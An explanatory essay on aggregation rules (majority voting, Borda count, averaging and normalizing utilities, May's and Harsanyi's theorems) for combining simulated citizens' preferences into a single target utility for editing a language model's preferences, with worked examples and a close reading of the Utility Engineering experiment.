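# Aggregation rules for turning simulated citizens' preferences into a single target utility

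## What a target utility is and why the rule for combining preferences matters

An aggregation rule, such as the voting rule in an election, turns the preferences of many people into one ranking, score or choice. These rules also matter in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because developers may want a language model to have the preferences of a public instead of those it happened to acquire in training. Asking the whole public is expensive. It is cheaper to have a language model play citizens with different ages, jobs and politics, and then train a model to match their answers to a long list of questions. But the simulated citizens disagree, and the model has to be trained toward a single target, so someone must choose a rule for combining their preferences. The same answers can yield quite different targets under different rules.

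Real people disagree in the same way. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible chatbot replies to prompts on contested subjects. On average, they agreed about 80% of the time with rankings a model derived from OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour. Disagreements with the model's rankings clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI conceded that some disagreements among the participants leave no single default that would satisfy everyone.

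In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria for a good reply that these participants had written or rated. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is that it should include the relevant Islamic context. To score a model against such a list, the team multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it, so a criterion with sixteen raters weighs twice as much as one with a single rater and the same average. The data don't determine the choice of a fourth root, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that other aggregation choices would produce other scores.

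### The basic terms

A persona is a language model prompted to answer as one described person. A panel is the set of personas whose answers the developer combines. Neither term implies that the simulation is accurate, and there is some reason to think it often isn't. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) put eight policy questions from Korean national surveys to 640 personas. Within demographic groups, the share of personas taking a given side differed from the share of real respondents by 29 percentage points on average. The personas were also too alike. When a survey question asked for two choices from a list, two personas of the same sex, age, education and region gave exactly the same answer in 46 to 47% of cases, compared with 4 to 8% for real respondents matched in the same way. No aggregation rule can correct this, since a rule only combines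 the answers it gets. A panel that disagrees less than its public does may also make the choice of rule look less important than it would be for the public.

An outcome is a described state of the world. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the paper that proposed editing language models' preferences to match those of a simulated public, used a list of 500 outcomes, ranging from a 10% fall in global poverty to receiving a kayak. In a pairwise choice, the persona or model is shown two outcomes, labelled A and B, and must reply with the letter of the one it prefers. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders because a model without a clear preference often picks the same letter regardless of which outcome it labels. Averaging over the two orders turns those replies into a 50-50 answer. The vote share of one outcome over another is the fraction of the panel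 that prefers the first to the second.

A utility is a number given to each outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Such numbers exist for any finite list of outcomes if the preferences are complete, meaning that every pair of outcomes can be compared, and transitive, meaning that whoever prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The preferences fix only the order of the numbers, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same ranking as 300, 2 and 1. This is harmless for one persona but becomes a serious problem when adding up the utilities of several.

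Choices are noisy in practice, so researchers usually infer utilities with a random utility model, a statistical model in which choices come from hidden utilities plus noise. The one most widely used in training language models is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability of choosing x over y as

P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y))))

where u(x) and u(y) are the two hidden utilities. Equal utilities give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives about 90%. Fitting the model means searching for the utilities that would have made the observed choices most probable. In the older Thurstone model, which Mazeika and colleagues used, each outcome's utility varies along a bell curve of its own, and the probability of a choice depends on the gap between the two means relative to the combined spread. Under either model the spacing of the utilities acquires a meaning that a bare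 ranking lacks: wider gaps go with more consistent choices.

A utility usually fits a single language model's choices well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven recent models and predicted 94% of the held-out choices. It is less clear what such a utility amounts to beyond those choices. Zhou and Ackerman also told each model that if its essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Work written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of its comparisons, so the models could write better and the judges could tell.

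In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) raise a different doubt. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, from weakest to strongest, and compared each version with the same set of other outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer a better version of A to B. The share of comparisons in which GPT-5.4 chose the outcome held steady or rose at every step in only 41.3% of these series with reasoning off, and in 58.6% with it on. The test is strict because one small dip fails a whole series, but the results suggest that utilities fitted to a fixed list of outcomes extend poorly to near variants of them. However, Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models they tested named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions. A reasonable reading is that utilities summarize how a model chooses when asked to, but may not describe the rest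 of its behaviour well.

Utility editing means training a model so that its preferences match a target utility, which can be a list of utilities or a set of pairwise choice probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues, who call this utility control, tried it with a target taken from a simulated citizen assembly. They were partly motivated by the preferences they had found in unedited models. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States.

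### Ten personas and four rules

Even with a small panel, the result can depend heavily on the rule. Ten personas of three types compare three outcomes, A, B and C, and each persona votes for whichever outcome has the higher utility for it.

| Type | Number of personas | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Q | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 1 | 20 |

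Majority voting favours A. The six P personas prefer A to both B and C, outvoting the other four, and B beats C by 9 to 1, so the majority ranking is A, B, C. The Borda count, which with three outcomes gives 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each last, puts B ahead of A by one point. The simplest way to use the utilities themselves is to average them over the ten personas, and C wins easily under this rule. Range normalization rescales each persona's utilities before averaging so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1. This changes only R's utilities, to 0, 0.05 and 1, and B wins narrowly.

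| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Borda points | 12 | 13 | 5 | B |
| Mean of raw utilities | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.15 | C |
| Mean of range-normalized utilities | 0.600 | 0.605 | 0.250 | B |

So three different outcomes win under four rules, and nobody on the panel has changed their mind about anything.

There is an argument for each winner. A is the first choice of most of the panel, though the other four personas all rank it last. Nobody ranks B last. C wins because of one persona, R, and would still have the highest raw mean as long as R's utility for it stayed above 5.5. If R's utility of 20 means that R would really gain twenty times as much from C as a P persona would from A, the case for C is serious. If it only reflects the scale on which R's numbers happened to come out, there is no case for C. We cannot tell which is true from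 the votes, because R would vote the same way with a utility of 2. Rescaling simply assumes an answer, and the methods for doing it have their own problems. In this panel, P and Q together give A and B equal normalized totals, and R's 0.05 breaks the tie.

These differences affect what the edited model is trained to choose. Suppose it has to choose between A and C. If the target is the vote shares, the model should pick C 40% of the time. If the target is a majority label, which rounds the vote share to 0 or 1, it should never pick C. If the target is the raw mean utilities, converted to probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula, it should pick C about 82% of the time.

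Treating disagreement as noise and fitting a single random utility model to all ten personas' votes does not avoid the choice of a combining rule. The panel prefers A to B by 60% and B to C by 90%, which under Bradley-Terry implies that it prefers A to C by 93%. The actual share is 60%, because the four personas who put B above A also put C above A. No set of utilities reproduces all three shares, so the fit must compromise. If every pair counts equally, it ranks the outcomes by their Borda points, and B wins again even though no one chose the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) concludes more generally that when the people behind the data really disagree, fitting one score to their choices is preference aggregation as well as statistical estimation.

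### Where the question comes from

The study of such rules is called social choice theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces it to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth century, and credits its growth in the twentieth to Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black. Arrow's theorem of 1951 explains why the field has never settled on one best rule. It concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and it makes four demands of them:

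- The rule must work for any set of individual rankings.
- The group ranking must be complete and transitive.
- If everyone prefers x to y, so must the group.
- The group's order of x and y must depend only on how individuals order those two.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which one fixed person's preferences always prevail, meets all four.

In the ten-persona panel, the Borda count breaks the last demand. With C on the list, B leads A by 13 points to 12. Without C, A leads B by 6 to 4, although no persona has changed its preference between A and B. Whoever writes the list of outcomes can therefore change the result without changing any persona's preferences. Majority voting meets the last demand but can break the second, because majorities sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The theorem covers only rules that use rankings, so it doesn't apply to averaging utilities,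 but averaging has to assume that one persona's numbers mean the same as another's.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) applied these ideas to training language models in a position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They focused on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method in which people compare a model's outputs and a second model learns from those comparisons to score outputs. They argued that this method already combines people's preferences, and does so opaquely. In their example, 23 voters rank three options, and the winner depends on the voting rule. The Borda count elects C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and then counts again, elects A. Ranked pairs, which builds a ranking from the head-to-head majorities and drops the narrowest one when they conflict, elects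 B.

The paper also proposes something close to the panel of personas. Developers would train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate any response. They would then generate a large set of such characteristics to represent everyone the system affects, predict a rating for each simulated person, and combine the ratings into one social rating that serves as the reward in training. Conitzer and colleagues specify every step except the combining function. In a variant, the simulated people elect a single winning response and the model trains on that. A year later, *Utility Engineering* used simulated citizens to judge outcomes in the world rather than a chatbot's replies.

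A developer who never chooses a rule for combining preferences still uses one. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, as an implicit aggregation rule whose built-in values often go unexamined. The stage at which preferences are combined also matters. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) distinguishes fitting one model to everyone's pooled raw answers from fitting a model for each person and then either having the models vote or averaging them. Someone must also have the authority to decide how preferences are combined. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) treats this as a separate problem and studies it using group recommendations in which two established rules favour different options.

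Researchers have proposed four main kinds of target. The most direct copies the panel's votes on each question, as shares or as majority labels. Another averages the personas' utilities, so that a strong preference counts for more than a weak one. Some researchers reject a single position on contested matters and want the model to reproduce the panel's distribution of opinion. In generative social choice, a language model writes new options for the panel to judge instead of using a fixed list of outcomes.

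## Copying the panel's votes question by question

The simplest approach is to give every persona one vote on each question and train the model to answer as the panel voted. This doesn't require judging how much a persona cares about an outcome, so it avoids the doubt about R's utility of 20 in the ten-persona panel.

Besides being simple, copying the votes relies only on the personas' replies, which a developer can observe directly, whereas utilities must be inferred from those replies. Anyone can check the target by recounting the votes. Giving each persona one vote also treats the simulated citizens as equals, in a sense that most people already accept from elections. Finally, this method avoids comparing one person's feelings with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Arrow's view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". If he was right, an average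 of several personas' utilities has no meaning either, and only votes and rankings can be used.

### May's theorem

The best-known formal argument for majority voting is a theorem from May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*. It concerns a group choosing between two options, x and y. Each member prefers x, prefers y or is indifferent, and the rule returns x, y or a tie. May set four conditions:

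- The rule gives exactly one result for every possible combination of votes.
- The result depends on how many votes each side has, and not on who cast them (anonymity).
- If every voter changes sides, the result changes sides too (neutrality).
- If the result is x or a tie and one voter moves toward x, the result is then x (positive responsiveness).

Simple majority voting meets all four, and no other rule does.

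To prove this, suppose three of six personas vote for x, three vote for y, and the rule picks x. If all six switch their votes, neutrality requires the rule to pick y. But there are still three votes on each side, so anonymity requires the same result as before. The rule must therefore declare a tie. If one persona then moves from y to x, positive responsiveness turns the tie into a win for x. So x must win 4 to 2, and by the same step it must win 5 to 1 and 6 to 0. By neutrality, y wins when the counts are reversed.

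Using a different rule for two options therefore means giving up one of the conditions. *Kenneth O. May* (Hansen, 2009) lists rules that each break just one. Counting one member's vote twice breaks anonymity, requiring a two-thirds majority for x breaks neutrality, and declaring a tie unless everyone agrees breaks positive responsiveness. Sometimes there is a good reason to give one up. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the presumption of innocence justifies treating a jury's two possible verdicts differently. A developer might likewise want a model to favour the status quo unless a large majority of the panel wants a change.

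With more than two options, the theorem no longer singles out majority voting. May thought the general case reduced to the two-option case, because the group's preferences on each pair together give its full preferences. Arrow objected, as Hansen recounts, that this works only if the group's pairwise preferences are transitive. Arrow added that with three or more options many rules satisfy the conditions, including plurality voting and the Borda count. His objection applies only partly to copying votes question by question, since each question has only two options. But the aim is to give a model preferences over hundreds of outcomes, and the theorem doesn't ensure that the majority preferences across questions are transitive.

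The theorem also assumes that a vote records which option a member prefers, but not how strongly. If members could rate each option from 0 to 10, adding up the ratings would satisfy close analogues of all four conditions. May therefore justified majority voting only among rules that ignore intensity, without arguing that intensity should be ignored. Because his rules return a winner or a tie, the theorem supports majority labels but has no bearing on whether a model should choose x 60% of the time because 60% of the panel does.

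### The *Utility Engineering* experiment

Mazeika and colleagues tried this kind of target in February 2025, using 12,746 pairwise questions built from 373 outcomes. Their default sampling formula gives 6,373 pairs for 373 outcomes, exactly half that total, so they probably asked about each pair in both orders. Those pairs would be about 9% of all possible pairs.

For each question, Mazeika and colleagues drew six citizen profiles from US census data, added a political party to each at random, and had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, play each citizen. The prompt told each persona to consider the biases and beliefs associated with its profile. Each persona then voted for one of the two outcomes without discussing the question with the others. The target was the vote share, which could take only seven values, from 0/6 to 6/6. They preferred vote shares because these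 show finer differences in the assembly's preferences than the winner alone.

They then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to give the same answers. The main part of the loss, averaged over the training questions, is the cross-entropy

L = −p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B)

where p is the vote share of the outcome labelled A, and P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the model replies with each letter. This loss is lowest when P(A) equals p. After a 4 to 2 vote, for example, p is 0.67. A model that answers A with probability 0.67 has a loss of 0.64, an indifferent model has 0.69, and a model that is 99% sure of A has 1.54. Training therefore penalizes a model for being too confident in the winner as well as for picking the loser.

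Training only on such questions could damage the model's other abilities, so the loss has another term. The team ran ordinary instructions and replies through both the model in training and a copy of the original, and compared their hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. The term is the sum over layers of the squared distance between the two:

L_LM = Σ ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

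Here h(x) is a layer's hidden state for text x in the model being trained, and h₀(x) is the same layer's hidden state in the original model. Mazeika and colleagues also froze the final step that converts hidden states into word probabilities, so if the hidden states on ordinary text don't change, the model's ordinary replies don't change either. They minimized the unweighted sum of the two terms, going through 10,196 training questions twice and keeping another 2,550 for testing.

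After training, the model's choices on the test questions matched the majority of the six personas 90.6% of the time, up from 73.2% before, so disagreement fell by about two thirds. Each outcome appears in about 55 training questions on average, so the test questions mostly pair outcomes that the model has already seen in other combinations. The results therefore show that the model can fill in missing comparisons, but not how it would judge an unfamiliar outcome.

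The evidence for wider effects comes from politics. Mazeika and colleagues measured the utilities that several models assign to 150 US policy proposals, and did the same for more than 30 simulated politicians and party averages. They reduced the results to a two-dimensional map, whose main axis runs roughly from left to right and accounts for 74% of the variation. Unedited models cluster together on this map, which the team took as a sign of left-leaning bias. After training on the assembly's votes, Llama-3.1-8B moved away from the cluster, and the team concluded that its political bias was visibly lower.

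This is encouraging, but the team gave no number for the change. The map and the votes also come from the same model, because Llama-3.3-70B simulated both the politicians and the citizens. A panel with about equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would also be expected to move a left-leaning model toward the middle. The result still suggests that the training affected political preferences generally. How far it had to generalize is unclear, because the team's wider list of outcomes already contained some policies, such as a national carbon tax.

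Utility maximization, the share of open-ended questions in which a model's answer is its highest-utility option, fell from 36.6% before editing to 30.0% after. Mazeika and colleagues described it as mostly preserved, which is fair, although the drop is nearly a fifth. The low figures matter more than the drop. If a model gives its highest-utility option in under a third of open-ended questions, changing its answers to A-or-B questions may not change much else that it does.

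The version that Mazeika and colleagues published later in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, has the same pipeline and numbers, but they now call the method a proof of concept and warn that the experiment uses language models as stand-ins for human participants. They also point out that the outcome descriptions don't state the starting point. For example, a model may assign little value to news of a cure for cancer if it treats cancer as already cured.

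Outcomes addressed to "you" are hard to compare across different models, and the same difficulty affects a panel. The published examples include "You receive $500,000" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". Personas with high and low household incomes judge such outcomes from different starting points. Worse, "you" refers to the persona during voting but to the language model during training. If the 373 outcomes include items like these, training teaches the model to value receiving money about as much as a simulated American would. No aggregation rule can fix this, but a developer could easily avoid it by describing outcomes in the third person.

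### Training on shares and testing on majorities

The team trained the model on vote shares but tested it against majority labels. Suppose the panel splits 4 to 2 in favour of A. A model that chooses A with probability 0.67 has learned the share, one at 0.99 has learned to follow the majority, and one at 0.51 has learned very little. The test counts all three as correct because each is more likely to choose A. So the 90.6% measures how often the edited model leans the same way as the panel, but not how closely it reproduces the panel's vote shares. The team could have measured this by reporting the average gap between the model's probabilities and the vote shares on the test questions.

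A model trained on vote shares can follow different aggregation rules depending on how it picks its answers. If it samples from its probabilities, a share of 0.67 means that it gives the minority's answer one time in three, which amounts to drawing one persona at random and doing what that persona prefers. If it always gives its most probable answer, it follows the majority every time, just as it would if it had been trained on majority labels. A developer can therefore change the aggregation rule after training by changing a sampling setting, and might not realize it.

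### What six votes can and cannot show

Six votes are a very small sample. Suppose that 60% of the simulated population prefers A to B, and that the team draws six personas at random. The probability that exactly k of them vote for A is

C(6, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(6−k)

where C(6, k) is the number of ways to choose k personas out of six. Adding up the cases with four, five or six votes for A gives a 54% chance that the panel's majority is the right one. There is a 28% chance of a tie and an 18% chance that the majority prefers B. The vote share itself typically misses the true share by √(0.6 × 0.4 / 6), or 20 percentage points.

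| Panel size | Right majority | Tie | Wrong majority | Typical error of the vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54% | 28% | 18% | 20 points |
| 25 | 85% | impossible | 15% | 10 points |
| 100 | 97% | 1% | 2% | 5 points |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1.5 points |

Closer questions need many more voters. If the true split is 52 to 48, a panel of 100 finds the right majority only 62% of the time, and even a panel of 1,000 gets it wrong about once in ten. Lopsided questions need far fewer voters. At 80 to 20, six votes give the right majority 90% of the time and the wrong one only 2% of the time. Adding one voter to an odd-numbered panel doesn't make it more accurate if a coin toss settles ties. On a 60–40 question, five voters and six voters are both right 68% of the time.

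The damage to training is smaller than the table suggests, at least when the target is the vote share. Over many draws, the share from six random votes averages the true 60%. Because the cross-entropy loss is linear in p, the errors in individual shares tend to cancel as the model trains on many related questions. With about 55 training questions per outcome and six votes per question, each outcome figures in roughly 330 votes. Majority labels do not average to the true share. On the same 60–40 question, the average label is 68% from six votes, counting a tie as one half, and 85% from 25 votes. The target then depends on the size of the panel, which has nothing to do with what the population prefers. This is a good reason to train on shares when the panel is small.

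In the test, by contrast, the noise does not cancel, because each question is scored against its own six votes. A model that always picked the outcome the simulated population prefers would match the panel's majority in only 75% of untied cases on questions that split the population 60–40, rising to 91% for a 70–30 split and 98% for 80–20. (Mazeika and colleagues do not explain how they scored ties.) So the edited model could hardly have reached 90.6% unless most of the questions were fairly lopsided for the simulated citizens. It may well agree with the majority of the whole simulated population more than 90.6% of the time. But the lopsidedness could be an artefact of the simulation, since personas tend to be too alike, as Jang and colleagues found with their Korean panel.

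The team also drew new profiles for every question, so by design no fixed group of citizens answered the whole list. About 76,000 votes went into the targets. With only six votes per question this was sensible, because a fixed panel of six would have repeated the quirks of the same six people 12,746 times. However, two fresh panels facing the same 60–40 question will reach opposite majorities about 20% of the time, so some of the inconsistency in the targets comes from the draw rather than from anyone's preferences. The alternative is a larger fixed panel that answers every question. A panel of 200 would have had to cast about 2.5 million votes, which is expensive but feasible, and a developer could reduce that number by asking fewer questions.

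Adding personas reduces only the sampling error. A thousand personas would cut that error to 1.5 points, but would do nothing about an error like the 29 points in the Korean comparison. Condorcet's jury theorem, which is sometimes taken as a reason to trust large majorities, applies to questions with a factually right answer. If each voter is independently more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, if each voter is more likely to be wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong. Preferences over outcomes often have no right answer, but the question of what the real public prefers does. Personas played by one model don't answer that question independently, because they share the model's mistaken beliefs about the people they imitate.

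### The objection from strength of feeling

The main objection to counting votes is that votes don't record how much each voter cares. Political scientists call this the intensity problem. *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) opens with two couples deciding what to do after dinner. Three of the four have mild preferences. The fourth, Mr. Smith, is tired and strongly prefers not to play bridge. If the other three favour bridge, Mr. Smith is outvoted and has to play.

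Suppose four personas on a panel each prefer A to B by 0.1 units of utility, two each prefer B to A by 5 units, and the units are comparable across personas. A wins the vote 4 to 2, although choosing it produces a total gain of 0.4 units and a total loss of 10. A model trained on this vote learns to impose large losses on a few people for small gains to many. If the same minority loses on question after question, it gets no benefit from having equal votes.

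However, vote shares partly reflect the intensity of preferences if the personas answer noisily. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a persona that prefers A by 0.1 chooses it only 52% of the time, while one that prefers B by 5 chooses it more than 99% of the time. The expected share for A in this panel is then 35%, and B wins. But the effect soon levels off, and a persona that prefers B by 50 has hardly more influence than one that prefers it by 5. The effect also depends on how the developer samples the personas' replies, and it is hard to see why a technical setting should decide how much strong feelings count. If each persona always gives its most probable answer, A's share returns to 67%.

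Defenders of one persona, one vote can reply that intensity is hard to measure and easily inflated. Real people have a reason to exaggerate if they know that strong feelings count for more. Personas have no such motive, but whoever writes their prompts can produce the same effect, even by accident. *Utility Engineering* prompted Democratic personas not to assume far-left ideologies and Republican personas not to assume moderate ones. Taken literally, these instructions make the Republicans more extreme than the Democrats. If the target were an average of utilities, the instructions could make Republican preferences count for more on every political question. One persona, one vote limits the damage from a badly written or dishonest prompt, because a prompt's instructions matter only where they change which outcome a persona picks, and no persona can count for more than one sixth of the result.

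The reply is persuasive about crude measures of intensity, but it doesn't show that ignoring intensity is the lesser error. In *Balancing Democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan tried to compare the two errors by measuring how much each voting rule is expected to erode the principle it violates. Majority voting violates the principle of giving suitable weight to intensity, while plurality voting and the Borda count violate the principle of respecting the majority. Majority voting did better than the Borda count but worse than plurality voting, so by this measure, whether taking account of intensity is worthwhile depends on which rule is used to do it. The comparison doesn't help with a single A-or-B question, because all three rules give the same winner when there are only two options.

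Whether the target should reflect strength of preference depends on what it is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that relying on rankings alone is easier to justify for a voting method than for a method of evaluating how good different states of society are. Amartya Sen argued that a planner making such evaluations may need information about people's welfare that rankings leave out. A target utility comes from something like an election, but the edited model would use it to evaluate which states of the world are worth bringing about and what to give up for them. On balance, this seems to favour including intensity whenever a usable measure of it exists. The *Utility Engineering* votes can't supply such a measure for individual personas, because a persona that answers only one question yields neither a ranking nor utilities. To account for strength of preference, a developer has to keep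 the same personas for many questions.

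## Averaging utilities, and Harsanyi's theorem as its justification

A developer who keeps the same personas for many questions can fit a utility to each persona's answers and train the model toward a weighted sum of them:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here U₁(x) is the first persona's utility for outcome x, and w₁ is its weight. If every weight is 1/n, the target is the mean utility. A persona that cares a lot about an outcome moves the target more than one that barely cares, so Mr. Smith's hatred of bridge might be enough to get him a quiet evening.

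Majority voting can leave every persona worse off, which gives people who favour averaging utilities an argument that doesn't depend on sympathy for outvoted minorities. Suppose three personas vote on three proposals. Each proposal raises two personas' utilities by 1 and lowers the third's by 3, and each persona is the loser once. Every proposal passes by 2 to 1. But if the model carries out all three, each persona gains 2 and loses 3, and so ends up worse off than if the model had done nothing. A model that maximized the sum of utilities would reject each proposal, because each lowers the total by 1.

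*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI system that maximizes anything other than a weighted sum of people's utilities can choose something worse for everyone. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that AI should do what humanity would endorse on reflection.) The post relies on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

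### Utilities from lotteries

The theorem is about lotteries, which give each outcome a probability. An example is a 30% chance that global poverty falls by 10% and a 70% chance that nothing changes. It assumes that preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four:

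- Completeness: the persona can compare any two lotteries, and not only any two outcomes.
- Transitivity: its preferences between lotteries are transitive, like those between outcomes.
- Independence: if it prefers lottery p to lottery q, mixing the same chance of a third lottery r into both doesn't change that. A persona that prefers A to B must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
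- Continuity: if it prefers p to q and q to r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse. No outcome is so good or so terrible that the tiniest chance of it settles the matter.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone who satisfies such axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. We can infer a persona's utilities from its choices by setting the utility of its worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. If the persona is indifferent between outcome x for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, then x has a utility of 0.7. The values 0 and 1 are arbitrary, because multiplying all the utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change any choice.

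### The theorem and why it holds

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) assumed that each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy the expected utility axioms, and that the group's do too. He also assumed Pareto indifference, which means that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Together, these assumptions imply that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant, even though none of them assumes that utilities should be added.

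A panel of two personas, Ann and Bob, and five outcomes shows where the sum comes from.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Bob's utility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Group's utility | 0 | a | b | ? | ? |

The zero point of the group's utility scale is arbitrary, so we can set the group's utility for A to 0. We'll write a and b for the group's utilities for B and C. First, we compare a coin toss between A and D with one between B and C. Ann and Bob each have an expected utility of 0.5 from either toss, so both are indifferent. The group must then be indifferent too, which makes its utility for D equal to a + b. Next, we compare E with a lottery that gives B a 60% chance, C 30% and A 10%. Ann's expected utility is 0.6 from either and Bob's is 0.3, so the group's utility for E must be 0.6a + 0.3b. Every entry in the group's row is therefore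 a times Ann's utility plus b times Bob's.

The general proof does this for any table. The difference between two lotteries is a list of numbers, one per outcome, that add up to zero. A persona is indifferent between the lotteries if multiplying each number by the persona's utility for that outcome and adding the products gives zero. Pareto indifference requires that whenever this sum is zero for every persona, it is also zero for the group. By a standard result in linear algebra, the group's row of utilities must then be a weighted sum of the personas' rows plus a constant.

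So far, the group only has to be indifferent whenever Ann and Bob both are, so a and b could be negative. A group that wanted the opposite of whatever they wanted would meet this condition. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, deliberately keeps the condition this weak so that the group can go against a sociopath when nobody else cares either way. Most people will want a stronger condition, and Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, sets out what stronger conditions add. If the group must find p at least as good as q whenever everyone does, no weight is negative. If it must also prefer p whenever everyone finds p at least as good and at least one person prefers it, every weight is positive. In the example, Ann prefers B to A and Bob is indifferent, so this last condition requires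 a to be greater than zero.

Pivato's last condition makes the weights unique, apart from a common multiple. For each person, there must be two lotteries that this person ranks differently and everyone else is indifferent between. With 500 outcomes, at most 499 personas can meet this condition together, so a larger panel always fails it. If a panel includes 499 personas who meet it among themselves, they are never all indifferent between two different lotteries, and Pareto indifference imposes no constraint. Any utility is then a weighted sum of theirs if negative weights are allowed. For large panels, the theorem therefore restricts the target utility only by requiring positive weights.

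### What the theorem leaves open

Requiring positive weights still leaves many possible targets. In the ten-persona panel, C wins under equal weights on the raw utilities. Dividing R's weight by 20 makes B win, and also doubling the weight of each of the six P personas makes A win. All three targets are weighted sums with positive weights, so the theorem permits them all.

The choice of weights depends on the choice of units. Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* that rescaling a person's utility and adjusting their weight to match leaves the sum unchanged. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until someone fixes the units, for example by range normalization. Harsanyi at first accepted that different observers would weight people differently. He later proposed choosing the units so that the weights are equal, but Mongin and Pivato object that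 no assumption of the theorem justifies this.

Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights. He imagined an impartial observer who must choose between states of society, with an equal chance of becoming each of its members. If the observer satisfies the axioms, the value of a state is the mean of the members' utilities. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, a forum post, quotes him as holding that this needs no additional ethical postulates. However, the observer has to compare being Ann in one state with being Bob in another, and Mongin and Pivato doubt that anyone can do this in general. A person can imagine having some of Cleopatra's tastes, but presumably not all of them.

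d’Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, reach equal weights without the observer. They add an anonymity condition, under which it makes no difference who has which utility. This is attractive as a principle of equality, but it already treats a utility of 1 as meaning the same for everyone. It can't tell us whether R's utility of 20 is genuine.

The theorem also assumes the group has already been chosen, so it applies equally well to a panel of Americans, of everyone alive, or of six people.

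### Whether the sum measures welfare

Harsanyi thought he had given utilitarianism, the view that the best state of affairs has the greatest total welfare, the foundation it lacked. The economists Amartya Sen and, later, John Weymark disagreed. They granted for the sake of argument that the group maximizes a sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, but they denied that these utilities measure welfare.

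Mongin and Pivato illustrate the difficulty with an example about money. Suppose someone prefers a coin toss between $1,000 and nothing to $500 for certain. Then the utility of $1,000 exceeds that of $500 by more than the utility of $500 exceeds that of nothing. This only restates the person's attitude to the gamble, and doesn't show that the second $500 brings more satisfaction than the first. If every utility is positive, the square roots of the utilities rank all lotteries in the same order, though a lottery's number is no longer the average of its outcomes' numbers. Taking square roots can reverse which gap is larger. For example, utilities of 1, 4 and 8 for nothing, $500 and $1,000 have gaps of 3 and 4, but their square roots have gaps of 1 and about 0.8.

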